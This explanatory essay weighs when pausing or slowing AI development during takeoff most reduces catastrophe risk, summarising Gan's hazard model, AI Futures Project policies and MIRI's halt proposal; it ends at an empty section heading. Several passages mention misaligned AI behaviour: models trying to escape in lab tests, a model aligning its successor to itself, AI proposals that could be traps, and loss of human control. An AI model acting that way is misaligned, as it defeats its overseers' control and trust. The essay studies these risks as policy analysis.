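# The safety value of delaying AI progress, early and late in takeoff

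## What it means to delay AI progress, and at which stage

Delaying AI progress means making more capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. A company can hold back its own work, or governments can require every company to do so. The usual reason is to allow more time for safety research, which includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), understanding what happens inside models, and testing them for dangerous behaviour. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety progress takes time, and that developers need enough of it at each stage of AI development. Early on, researchers have only weak models to study, and most of the danger still lies in the future. Later they have stronger models, which may help with the research but are also more dangerous. A month of delay may therefore be worth more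 at one stage than at another.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models. The main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Much of the work of building a new model is software engineering, and AI models can do a growing part of it, so each better model shortens the work on the next. According to the essay *AI breakout time*, this means the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it.

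Takeoff is the period in which this feedback is strongest. It runs between two milestones described in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering. At that point, a company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Takeoff ends with top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Members of the group give median dates for the Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030. In their worked example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, though they stress that they are highly uncertain about this figure.

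The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a mathematical model around that example. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and so grows eightfold during takeoff. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so this growth makes research about 2.8 times as fast by the end. Gan also assumes that, on the same chips, research with a top-expert-dominating AI runs ten times as fast as research with an Automated Coder. Together, these effects make research 28 times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, so the frontier crosses the upper half of the range in roughly the last three months. Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data, but capability follows the same general pattern, slow at first and fast at the end, whenever better models make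 research more productive.

### Pauses, slowdowns and the use of a lead

A pause stops work on more capable models for a time, though people may keep using and studying existing ones. Suppose a company pauses for twelve months when it reaches the Automated Coder, then resumes development at its old pace. Every later milestone arrives twelve months late, so top-expert-dominating AI comes in month 30 instead of month 18. If the same pause starts in month 10, it delays only the milestones after that point. The delay will be shorter than twelve months if development runs faster after the pause, which may happen if unused chips and untried ideas have accumulated during it (an overhang).

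During a slowdown, capabilities keep advancing, but more slowly than they otherwise would. The delay grows with each milestone, and the design of the rule determines at which capability levels most of it occurs. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for building stronger models. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In the group's projections, the compute rule causes most of its delay at fairly low capability levels, while the rule on older models allows faster progress at those levels and slows progress more at high levels. Two slowdowns could therefore delay the final milestone to the same date but give researchers very different amounts of time with strong models.

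A company or country can also slow down alone by using its lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. This delays its own milestones but does not stop the rival, so it can postpone the date at which anyone first reaches a given capability only until the rival gets there. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate about pausing AI, gave the example that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right pause would last 1.9999 years. The AI Futures Project estimates that the actual American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) observed in *Slowing AI: Crunch time* that a laboratory that uses up its lead now cannot use it later.

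### Hazard and safety knowledge

Comparing delays at different stages requires a measure of danger over time. Gan uses the hazard, which is the current chance per month of catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over the months, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because catastrophe can happen in a given month only if it has not happened already.

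Gan separates two sources of hazard, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard is the danger that exists while there is a model of a given capability. It accumulates with time, because the longer people run a model, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It accumulates with capability gained, however long the gain takes.

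A slowdown spreads the same gain in capability over more months, which adds state hazard but leaves total step hazard unchanged. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and the steps must still be taken when it ends. On this accounting, delay reduces risk only through what people learn or build in the extra time. This assumes that a step is equally dangerous whether a company takes it in a week or a year. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, holds that going too quickly is itself a risk, and a greater one late in takeoff.

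What people learn enters the model as a stock of safety knowledge. Methods for aligning and testing today's models go on protecting people from later ones, so research done in one month lowers the hazard of everything that follows. In symbols, with S for the stock of knowledge:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × pace) × e^(−S)

The safety yield is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, it is 8.3 percent for a company that devotes its usual share of compute to safety. The reductions compound, so a year of this research leaves about 36 percent of the later hazard. Gan acknowledges that the yield is the weakest number in the model, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. Gan worked backwards from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, whose worked example has good regulation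 cutting the probability of catastrophe during takeoff from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The basic scenario also assumes complete transfer, meaning that knowledge from early models protects just as well against the strongest ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete by then, early research is worth less.

### The value of one more month

The marginal value of delay is the fall in catastrophe risk from one more month of delay at a given stage. For a short pause, after which development continues exactly as it would have done, Gan derives a simple expression for it, in units of total hazard:

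value of a month = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, A is all the remaining hazard, and w is the state hazard of waiting for a month with the current model. At the start of takeoff, Gan's figures are 0.086 for m, 1.386 for A and 0.002 for w, so a month's delay reduces total hazard by about 0.117. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent.

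As takeoff proceeds, the hazard still ahead shrinks because some of the dangerous steps are over, and waiting becomes riskier because the current model is more dangerous. Both changes favour early delay. But stronger models may make safety research more productive, which would raise m and favour late delay. Much of the disagreement about timing is about how quickly m rises compared with the other two changes.

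The question is at which stage a month of delay lowers catastrophe risk most, holding the total months of delay fixed. Fixing the total separates when to delay from how much to delay. This assumption suits a company with a lead over its competitors, since every month of the lead it uses early is unavailable later. It suits public policy less well. Stein-Perlman thought that rules slowing dangerous AI today would mostly make similar rules more likely in the future, in which case early delay need not reduce late delay.

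"One more month" can mean several things. Rivals and treaty negotiators count calendar months. Even calendar months need a reference point, because a company can fall far behind its original schedule early on and catch up before the end. Gan therefore measures delay as the largest gap at any milestone, not just the last one.

The amount of safety research a pause yields depends on how the company uses its compute, as well as on how long the pause lasts. If the company moves its freed research compute into safety work, safety knowledge in Gan's scenario grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, so a twelve-month pause yields the equivalent of 26 ordinary months of safety research. If it instead gives all its compute to customers, knowledge grows at half the usual rate, mostly from what staff learn by watching models in use, and the same pause yields the equivalent of six months.

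People who stress late delay are often thinking of the months that researchers spend close to dangerous capability. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the upper half of the capability range takes about three months and accounts for three quarters of the total hazard. A year's pause before takeoff only postpones those three months, while a year's pause in the middle of them extends them to fifteen. The AI Futures Project similarly says that starting a slowdown earlier mainly lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder, and lengthens takeoff itself to a lesser degree. Whether this is good or bad, the group says, depends on the capability levels at which the risk is concentrated.

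### From the 2023 letter to the debate on pacing

Public argument over when to pause AI became widespread with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories said they were not seeking a pause on AI development in general. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had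 come.

Few people defended those terms. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Alexander reported that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for what the letter requested. He described the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for one of the positions behind it. Most thought six months was too short to matter, because companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might come in one jump when it ended. The companies that cared most about safety were also the most likely to comply, so they would lose ground to the rest. Alexander thought more time for alignment research was a real benefit, but that a pause of this kind did little to make the most of it, and he asked which six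 months would be the right ones if companies were going to stop for that long.

In the same year Stein-Perlman argued that, roughly, time is more valuable in "crunch time", shortly before companies deploy the critical models, though he left open by how much. By 2026 the discussion had moved from pausing to pacing, which covers slowdowns as well as pauses. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, called for tools to steer the pace of development but not for a stop. People who favour restraint still disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, and considers time late in takeoff much more valuable than time early in it. Its members disagree about whether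 to start today. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) describes a split between people who would wait until human-level AI can help with safety research and people who, like him, would pause as soon as possible.

The debate has five main positions. Some people think delay is most valuable at the start of takeoff, when existing models are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. Gan obtains this result in the basic version of the model. Dickens and others want to pause before AI can automate AI research. Advocates of what Alexander calls a surgical pause would wait until shortly before dangerous AI, when researchers have much stronger models to experiment on. Later versions of the argument add that these models could do safety research for them. The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement that spreads takeoff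 over years. Its latest plan would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Critics such as Nora Belrose, who took part in the 2023 debate, argue that a pause adds risk because it hampers safety research, drives development to less careful places and may end in a sudden burst of progress.

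## The case for delay at the start of takeoff

People who want to delay at the start of takeoff give two reasons. Safety knowledge gained then can protect people from every stronger model that follows, and waiting is fairly safe because the model that exists during the wait is the weakest of the whole period. Both advantages shrink as takeoff goes on. In the basic version of Gan's model, from a working paper dated November 2026, a month of delay is worth three times as much at the Automated Coder as fifteen months later, and from about month 16 delay adds more danger than it removes.

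### From compute to danger

Gan models a frontier company's progress from the Automated Coder (capability 0) to top-expert-dominating AI (capability 1). At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, 50 percent for research on stronger models (capability research) and 5 percent for safety research. A pause therefore frees half of the company's compute, and its value depends partly on how the company uses that half.

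Extra compute adds to the stock of safety knowledge, S, with quickly diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, s:

learning, as a multiple of the usual rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05)

This is why moving all the capability research compute into safety makes learning only 2.16 times as fast, even though it raises s elevenfold, from 5 to 55 percent. If the company also moves the customers' compute into safety, learning becomes 2.74 times as fast.

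Gan sets state hazard and step hazard equal at every date on the full-speed path, with their total rising from an initial 0.0047 a month to 1.20 by the end of takeoff. These figures already account for the knowledge the company gains along the way. A month at the final rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. During a pause only the state hazard remains, so the monthly hazard is half as large, about 0.002 at first and 0.6 at the end.

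### How the value of a month follows

The formula mA − w comes from comparing two courses of development that differ only by a pause. In one, the company stops at some date, then takes every remaining step at the same pace, and with the same share of compute for safety, as it would have without the pause.

Each month the company waits, its current model continues to exist, which adds the model's state hazard, w. Researchers also add m to the stock of knowledge that month, which lowers all the remaining hazard, A, by a fraction of about m. A month of delay therefore removes about mA and adds w. At the start of takeoff, it removes 0.119 and adds 0.002, a net reduction in hazard of 0.117.

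A longer pause needs a correction. The danger of waiting declines during the pause as knowledge accumulates, and each further month of research acts on a smaller remainder. After a pause of d months, the hazard still ahead has fallen from A to A × e^(−md), and the wait itself has added w × (1 − e^(−md)) ÷ m. Subtracting the second from the saving in the first gives Gan's Proposition 4:

hazard saved = (mA − w) × (1 − e^(−md)) ÷ m

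The factor on the right is the effective length of the pause. At the usual rate of learning, a twelve-month pause has an effective length of about 7.48 months. The effective length is always positive, so a pause of any length lowers risk if and only if its first month does. At the start of takeoff, a twelve-month pause lowers total hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

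The formula gives no reason to end such a pause. If the pause lasted forever, total hazard would approach 0.027, a probability of less than 3 percent. Any limit has to come from outside the formula, such as a rival catching up.

### The same pause at later dates

For a company that would keep safety research at its usual share of compute during a pause, Gan's formulas give a risk of 75 percent if there is no pause.

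| Pause begins in month | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of a month's wait (w) | Value of a month (mA − w) | Catastrophe risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of a pause hardly changes over the first six months. A government that meant to pause at the Automated Coder but acted six months late would lose only three percentage points. After month 12 the value drops fast, turning negative at month 15.9. A year-long pause beginning in month 17 adds about 1.37 of hazard through waiting alone, almost as much as an entire takeoff at full speed.

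These dates depend on how the company uses its compute during the pause. If it moves its capability research compute into safety, a month's pause at the start is worth 0.255, and the value stays positive until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, a month's pause at the start is worth about 0.057, and the value turns negative at month 14.8. Dedicated safety work more than quadruples the value of a month's pause at the start but extends the period in which pausing helps by less than two months.

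How a company uses its compute during a pause matters as much as when the pause happens. A year's pause at the start leaves a risk of about 57 percent if customers get all the compute, 40 percent if safety research keeps its usual share, and 15 percent if safety research also gets the compute for capability research. If all compute goes to safety for the year, the risk falls to about 9 percent, but customers get no service in that time. Gan calculates that they would lose 51 percent of the value of AI services over two years and 4.7 percent over five. All these figures assume that the company does not catch up afterwards.

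Gan also simulated policies that each delay development by a year. The AI Futures Project's policy of reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research causes most of its delay at low capability levels, and it cut the risk by 59 percentage points. The rule allowing companies to use only older models for AI research causes delay mainly near the end, and cut the risk by 7 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the minimum shares also raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute. In another simulation, moving compute from customers to safety research without any delay cut the risk by 29 points.

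### Why an early month is worth more

The value of a month of delay falls by 0.078 between the start of takeoff and month 15. About five eighths of this fall comes from the rise in w, the danger of waiting, and the rest comes from the shrinking hazard ahead.

Gan also derives the rate at which the value changes. For a pause at the usual safety share, with a constant safety yield, it is:

change in value per month = −(rise in state hazard per unit of capability + m × step hazard per unit of capability) × pace × e^(−S)

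The first term in the brackets is the growing danger of waiting. The second covers dangerous steps the company has already taken, which new knowledge can no longer make safer. State hazard from earlier months cancels out because the knowledge gained in those months makes waiting safer by the same amount. As long as stronger models are more dangerous, neither term is negative, so the value of a month of delay cannot rise.

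The order of the months is therefore a much firmer result than the values in the table, because it does not depend on a takeoff of 18 months or a risk of 75 percent. When Gan repeated the calculation with a takeoff of 36 months, the best time for a year's pause was still the beginning. The order does depend on the assumptions that a month of safety research adds the same protection throughout takeoff and that early knowledge remains fully effective for later models. If the protection added by a month of research instead triples during takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, Gan finds that a year's pause should start in month 9.

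### An older model of when to launch

Gan credits the idea of weighing a month's learning against a month's exposure to a 2021 model by Damon Binder and to later work by Nick Bostrom. Binder considered the single decision of when to launch a superintelligent system. Humanity faces a background hazard until the launch, which carries a one-off risk that falls as safety work proceeds. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Binder found that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

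Suppose a launch today has an 80 percent chance of going well, and another year of research would raise this to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. If humanity has a 1 percent chance of perishing from other causes during that year, waiting raises the overall chance of success to about 81 percent. If the chance of perishing is 3 percent, waiting lowers the overall chance of success to about 79.5 percent, so it is better to launch immediately.

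Gan's condition is the same as Binder's, but in different units. If p is the probability that the rest of development goes well, the remaining hazard is A = −ln p. Research that reduces A by a small fraction m raises p by a fraction of about mA, so Binder's condition for the best launch date becomes mA = w.

The two models cover different decisions, however. Binder puts all the danger from AI into one step, so the only choice is how long to wait before taking it, whereas Gan spreads the danger over many steps, and the company can choose where among them to wait. In Gan's model, the danger of waiting also comes from AI itself, and it grows about 250-fold during takeoff. A constant hazard from some other source, such as nuclear war, would reduce the value of waiting by the same amount in every month, so it would not change which months are best for it.

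The same holds for a harm of delay that Bostrom stresses. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure, and a month's delay means another month of such deaths whenever it takes place. Bostrom nevertheless finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI (AI with general human-level abilities) and then pause briefly before full deployment. Gan accepts that a later pause can be worth more if stronger models make the safety research done during it more productive.

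### How much depends on the inputs

The figures for the length of takeoff, the risk at full speed and the effect of good regulation are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan chose the other main inputs for illustration, including the compute shares, the returns to safety research and the equal split between state and step hazard.

The 40 percent in the first row of the table is one of these inputs. Gan treated the group's preferred regulation as a twelve-month pause at the Automated Coder with compute held fixed, then chose the safety yield that makes such a pause leave a risk of exactly 40 percent, so the figure is not evidence that a year's pause would achieve this. The model's contribution is the comparison with other dates and other uses of compute.

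Gan's choice of a pause at the start also fits the source poorly, because the AI Futures Project was describing a regime in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Part of the regime's benefit would come from measures other than delay. For example, a company would have reason to use safer but less efficient designs, or to withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself. If such measures account for part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent, Gan's yield is too high. And if the group is right to value time late in takeoff more highly, a single yield may overstate what early research achieves and understate what late research achieves.

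An early pause can lower risk even if Gan has greatly overestimated the yield of safety research. A month's delay lowers risk whenever the yield, m, is greater than w ÷ A. With Gan's other numbers, that threshold is 0.0017 at the start of takeoff, about one fiftieth of the yield Gan assumes. At month 12 the yield has to be at least a sixth of the assumed figure, and at month 15 more than half of it. Since nobody has measured the yield, this is a strong argument for pausing early.

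The 75 percent figure is also at the high end of current estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for extreme outcomes. A lower risk shrinks A and w together, so the ranking of the months and the date at which the value turns negative stay the same, but the benefit of delay is smaller. A month's delay at the start of takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points if the full-speed risk is 75 percent, and by about 0.8 points if it is 10 percent. Whether that justifies the delay depends on its downsides, which Gan does not weigh against the risk.

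The claim that late delay does harm is weaker than the claim that early delay does more good. It relies on a steep rise in the danger of waiting, which occurs largely because Gan keeps state and step hazard equal throughout. Progress is 28 times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, so step hazard per month rises by at least that factor, and the equal split makes state hazard rise with it. The AI Futures Project's example doesn't require an equal split. If only a tenth of the hazard came from existing models, the value of a month's delay would stay positive until a little after month 17.

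Gan's basic version also counts no danger after takeoff, because it assumes that a top-expert-dominating AI still under control could help align its successors. This makes knowledge gained late in takeoff look less useful, since almost no danger remains for it to reduce. If the final model instead stayed as dangerous as it was on the last day of takeoff, and became safer only as research continued at the usual rate, the formula would give a month's delay a positive value throughout takeoff, falling to zero at the end, and an early month would still be worth more.

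Other omissions limit what a government could conclude from the model. Gan assumes that companies follow the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. The model represents a rival only as a fixed limit on delay, and a tight limit can rule out pauses that would otherwise be worthwhile. Gan, the paper's sole author, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked the output. A reader can verify the short derivation of mA − w by hand, but the simulations of whole policies are harder to check.

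The model begins at the Automated Coder, so it does not cover delay before takeoff, but its formula suggests that an even earlier pause would add little. At the start of takeoff, the danger of waiting cancels only 2 percent of the benefit from research. Pausing when models are safer still could recover at most that 2 percent, unless there is substantial danger before takeoff or research is more productive then. The case for pausing before AI can automate research therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds.

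## The case for pausing before AI can automate research

The best-known advocates of stopping before takeoff are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, calls for a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development.

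Their case for stopping early has three premises. Developers cannot rely on AI to do alignment research, because an AI able to do it would be dangerous and people could not check its work. Nobody knows which model will be the first dangerous one, so a developer who plans to stop at the last safe moment may miss it. Alignment is so hard that human researchers, perhaps with enhanced intelligence, may need decades to solve it. If all three are true, months gained late in takeoff are worth little.

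### Why not leave the research to AI

OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, set out to automate alignment research, and Anthropic has similar hopes. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes their responses to a weak and a strong version of this plan. In the weak version, AI only helps people understand what happens inside models. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a fairly unintelligent AI could do this, but argue that reading some of a model's thoughts does not align it, just as knowing what happens inside atoms does not stop a reactor melting down. In the strong version, AI does all the alignment work. They object that you "can't trust an AI like that, before you've solved the alignment problem".

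MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) that the first AIs with general human-level abilities may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. Stronger AIs would have a better chance, but building them carries more risk of the failure they are supposed to prevent. The plan to have AIs solve alignment also requires them either to be aligned already or to do useful work under control despite being misaligned. The team thinks both are unlikely and that developers would struggle to confirm either one. It accepts that a very cautious version of the plan might work, but calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

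Checking the results is a separate difficulty. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not tell whether an AI's solution was correct, or whether it was a trap. If a developer asks for a new proposal each time they find a flaw, the proposals eventually become too complicated for the developer to find flaws in, even if flaws remain. They add that alignment researchers have not shown that they can tell good plans from bad ones, even with years to think and plans written by people who aren't trying to deceive them.

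### No recognisable last safe moment

Waiting until late in takeoff to delay AI progress works only if developers stop in time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They think there is a decent chance that developers will lose control once AI can automate all AI research, and that this could happen quietly inside a laboratory. They offer the comparison that human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains but about four times larger. Someone looking only at the brains would find it hard to tell how large they had to be for their owners to reach the moon.

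Yudkowsky and Soares expect little help from warning signs. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* illustrates the problem with the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible whose operator fitted sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. The company had no theory of what this meant for the hull and kept diving. In June 2023 the vessel imploded, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a similar position, since they cannot say how a model's motives will change as it becomes more capable, or which measurements would reveal the change.

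A disaster might not lead to a pause either. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no unmistakable alarm while models are still weak enough to be safe. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might conclude that they needed a stronger AI to defend against the next one. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to warning signs such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests as "a collective shrug".

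Scher and colleagues give another reason to stop early, which holds even for people who are more hopeful about alignment. As long as existing models are safe, governments need to control only training, the process that produces new models. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe, they must also control inference, the running of finished models. Controlling inference requires much more intrusive inspection. A model that can automate AI research raises the same problem, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so weaken any limit on chips.

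### What a late month is worth on these premises

Gan's expression for the value of a month's delay is mA − w, where m is the month's gain in safety knowledge. The case for late delay then depends on m rising as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will. They think researchers without a theory will not know how to interpret experiments on stronger models, and they do not trust research done by the models.

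If they are right and m stays at its early level, early months are worth more, as in Gan's basic model. If m falls to nearly zero, a late month is worth about −w, because it adds a month's exposure to a dangerous model without reducing the later dangers. A false solution would be even worse if developers relied on it to go ahead.

However, a month's delay early in takeoff is worth more than one later only if AI helps safety research very little. With Gan's other numbers, a month's delay 12 months into takeoff is worth as much as one at the start if safety research has become about 1.3 times as productive. By month 15 it has to be 1.9 times as productive, and by month 17 more than five times. Even an AI that could not solve alignment would make month 12 the better choice if it made human researchers a third more productive, so the argument for pausing early has to rule out modest help from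 AI too.

A year's wait with an Automated Coder adds little danger in Gan's model, but the wait could add much more if alignment takes people decades. Suppose safety research reduces hazard at a tenth of the rate Gan assumes, while the risk at full speed is still 75 percent. Gan's formula then implies that lowering the risk to 10 percent takes about 25 years rather than two and a half, if the models in use during the wait are harmless. If they are as dangerous as those at the start of takeoff, a 25-year wait leaves a risk of about 30 percent. If the halt begins in month 12, the overall risk is nearly 90 percent, higher than the 75 percent risk of not stopping.

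These figures are only as reliable as Gan's illustrative inputs, but the reasoning does not depend on them. If people learn more slowly, they have to wait longer, and the models they have while waiting need to be safer.

### An off switch, then a halt

MIRI's proposals begin with giving the world the ability to halt AI development on demand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the same team, calls the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for this the Off Switch. A Halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without risking catastrophe. People who favor a later delay could also support building the Off Switch, since it does not commit anyone to a date for using it.

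The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets a stopping point before the creation of AI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. The team estimates that a halt by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

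The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. So that inspectors know where the chips are, any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

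Limits on computation would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in five years a developer could match today's models with about 1/240 of the computation, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. So the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine inspection. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

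The agreement has no fixed length. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for decades. The conditions for resuming could include a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Another possible condition is a single, cautious development project that is monitored globally. These conditions matter because a pause before takeoff does not by itself slow the takeoff that eventually follows.

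Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. They also accept that the agreement might fail before alignment is solved. Leaders would then have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of building superintelligence themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that a monitoring regime cannot last forever, and that humanity will need another way out.

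### Smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way out is to make people smarter. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that alignment does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but that people are nowhere near a solution and that believing they have one is poor evidence that they do. Researchers with enhanced intelligence might judge their own ideas more reliably. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they might design better treaties and institutions even if they could not solve alignment.

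The usual proposal is to select embryos for intelligence, perhaps over several rounds. The children would need about twenty years to grow up, so this route requires a very long halt. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) describes the resulting people as effectively a successor species that would be harder to align than AI.

The AI Futures Project recommends a plan that spreads takeoff over years, but it treats a much longer halt as a serious option that might be better. In a discussion of the plan, however, one of its authors doubted that human enhancement was as important as its supporters think, since enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and get there sooner.

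### Would early research apply to later systems?

One objection to an early halt is that researchers may not be able to do useful work on systems that don't exist yet. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among common arguments against slowing down. If safety research is best done just before dangerous systems arrive, developers should get as close to them as possible and then stop. If research done much earlier is useless, an early delay does little good, even if it may do no harm.

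Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers need a theory of how AI minds work, not a more powerful model to study. With a mature science, researchers could predict how a model's motives change with its intelligence, even for models nobody had built. They compare current alignment research to alchemy, in which half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold could all be hopeless. They also advise against the current approach to building AI, so methods that work only on today's models would be of limited use to them. Their proposed halt would leave existing models available for study, so researchers would not be confined to pure theory.

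This is a reasonable answer to the claim that early research must be useless, but it gives little reason to expect fast progress. By their own account, scientists have made little progress on understanding intelligence in seventy years. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* recalls that the economist Robin Hanson once asked researchers at an AI conference how far their field had come in twenty years. They said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level AI, which implied at least another century of work. Neural networks then overtook their whole approach. The reviewer suspects that the theory Yudkowsky and Soares want may be just as marginal to safety, and doubts that governments could enforce a shutdown for the decades needed to develop it.

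In Gan's terms, this dispute is about transfer, or how much of what researchers learn during the halt still protects people from later systems. If half of it does, researchers need roughly twice as many years as they would if all of it did. If almost none does, an early halt postpones the danger without reducing it.

### Could people check some of the work?

The same reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss help from AI too quickly. People can trust different AIs with different tasks, just as they trust other people in some situations but not others. The reviewer proposes AIs that are far better than people at prediction but have little drive to pursue goals of their own. Researchers would use them to forecast which alignment strategies will work. The reviewer is about 75 percent confident that the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely already exist, which would leave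 the easier job of identifying them.

Yudkowsky and Soares already accept limited help of this kind in interpretability. They would reply that what matters most is whether a method will still work on an AI capable of defeating humanity, which people cannot safely test in advance. People would have to take any forecast that it will work on trust. According to the review, an earlier MIRI paper, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, argues that some tasks require an AI so capable and goal-directed that it would cause a catastrophe if misaligned. The reviewer finds this argument coherent but has very different intuitions about which tasks safety research needs, and admits that neither side has a good way to settle the disagreement.

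Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is convincing against handing the whole alignment problem to AI and accepting its answer, but much weaker against using AI for work whose results people can test, such as finding flaws that researchers have deliberately planted in a model. Such help could make late months valuable even without solving alignment, because a modest gain in productivity is enough in Gan's model until late in takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt that developers could use those months safely, but they have not shown that the gain would be too small to matter.

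## The case for saving delay until AI can do safety research

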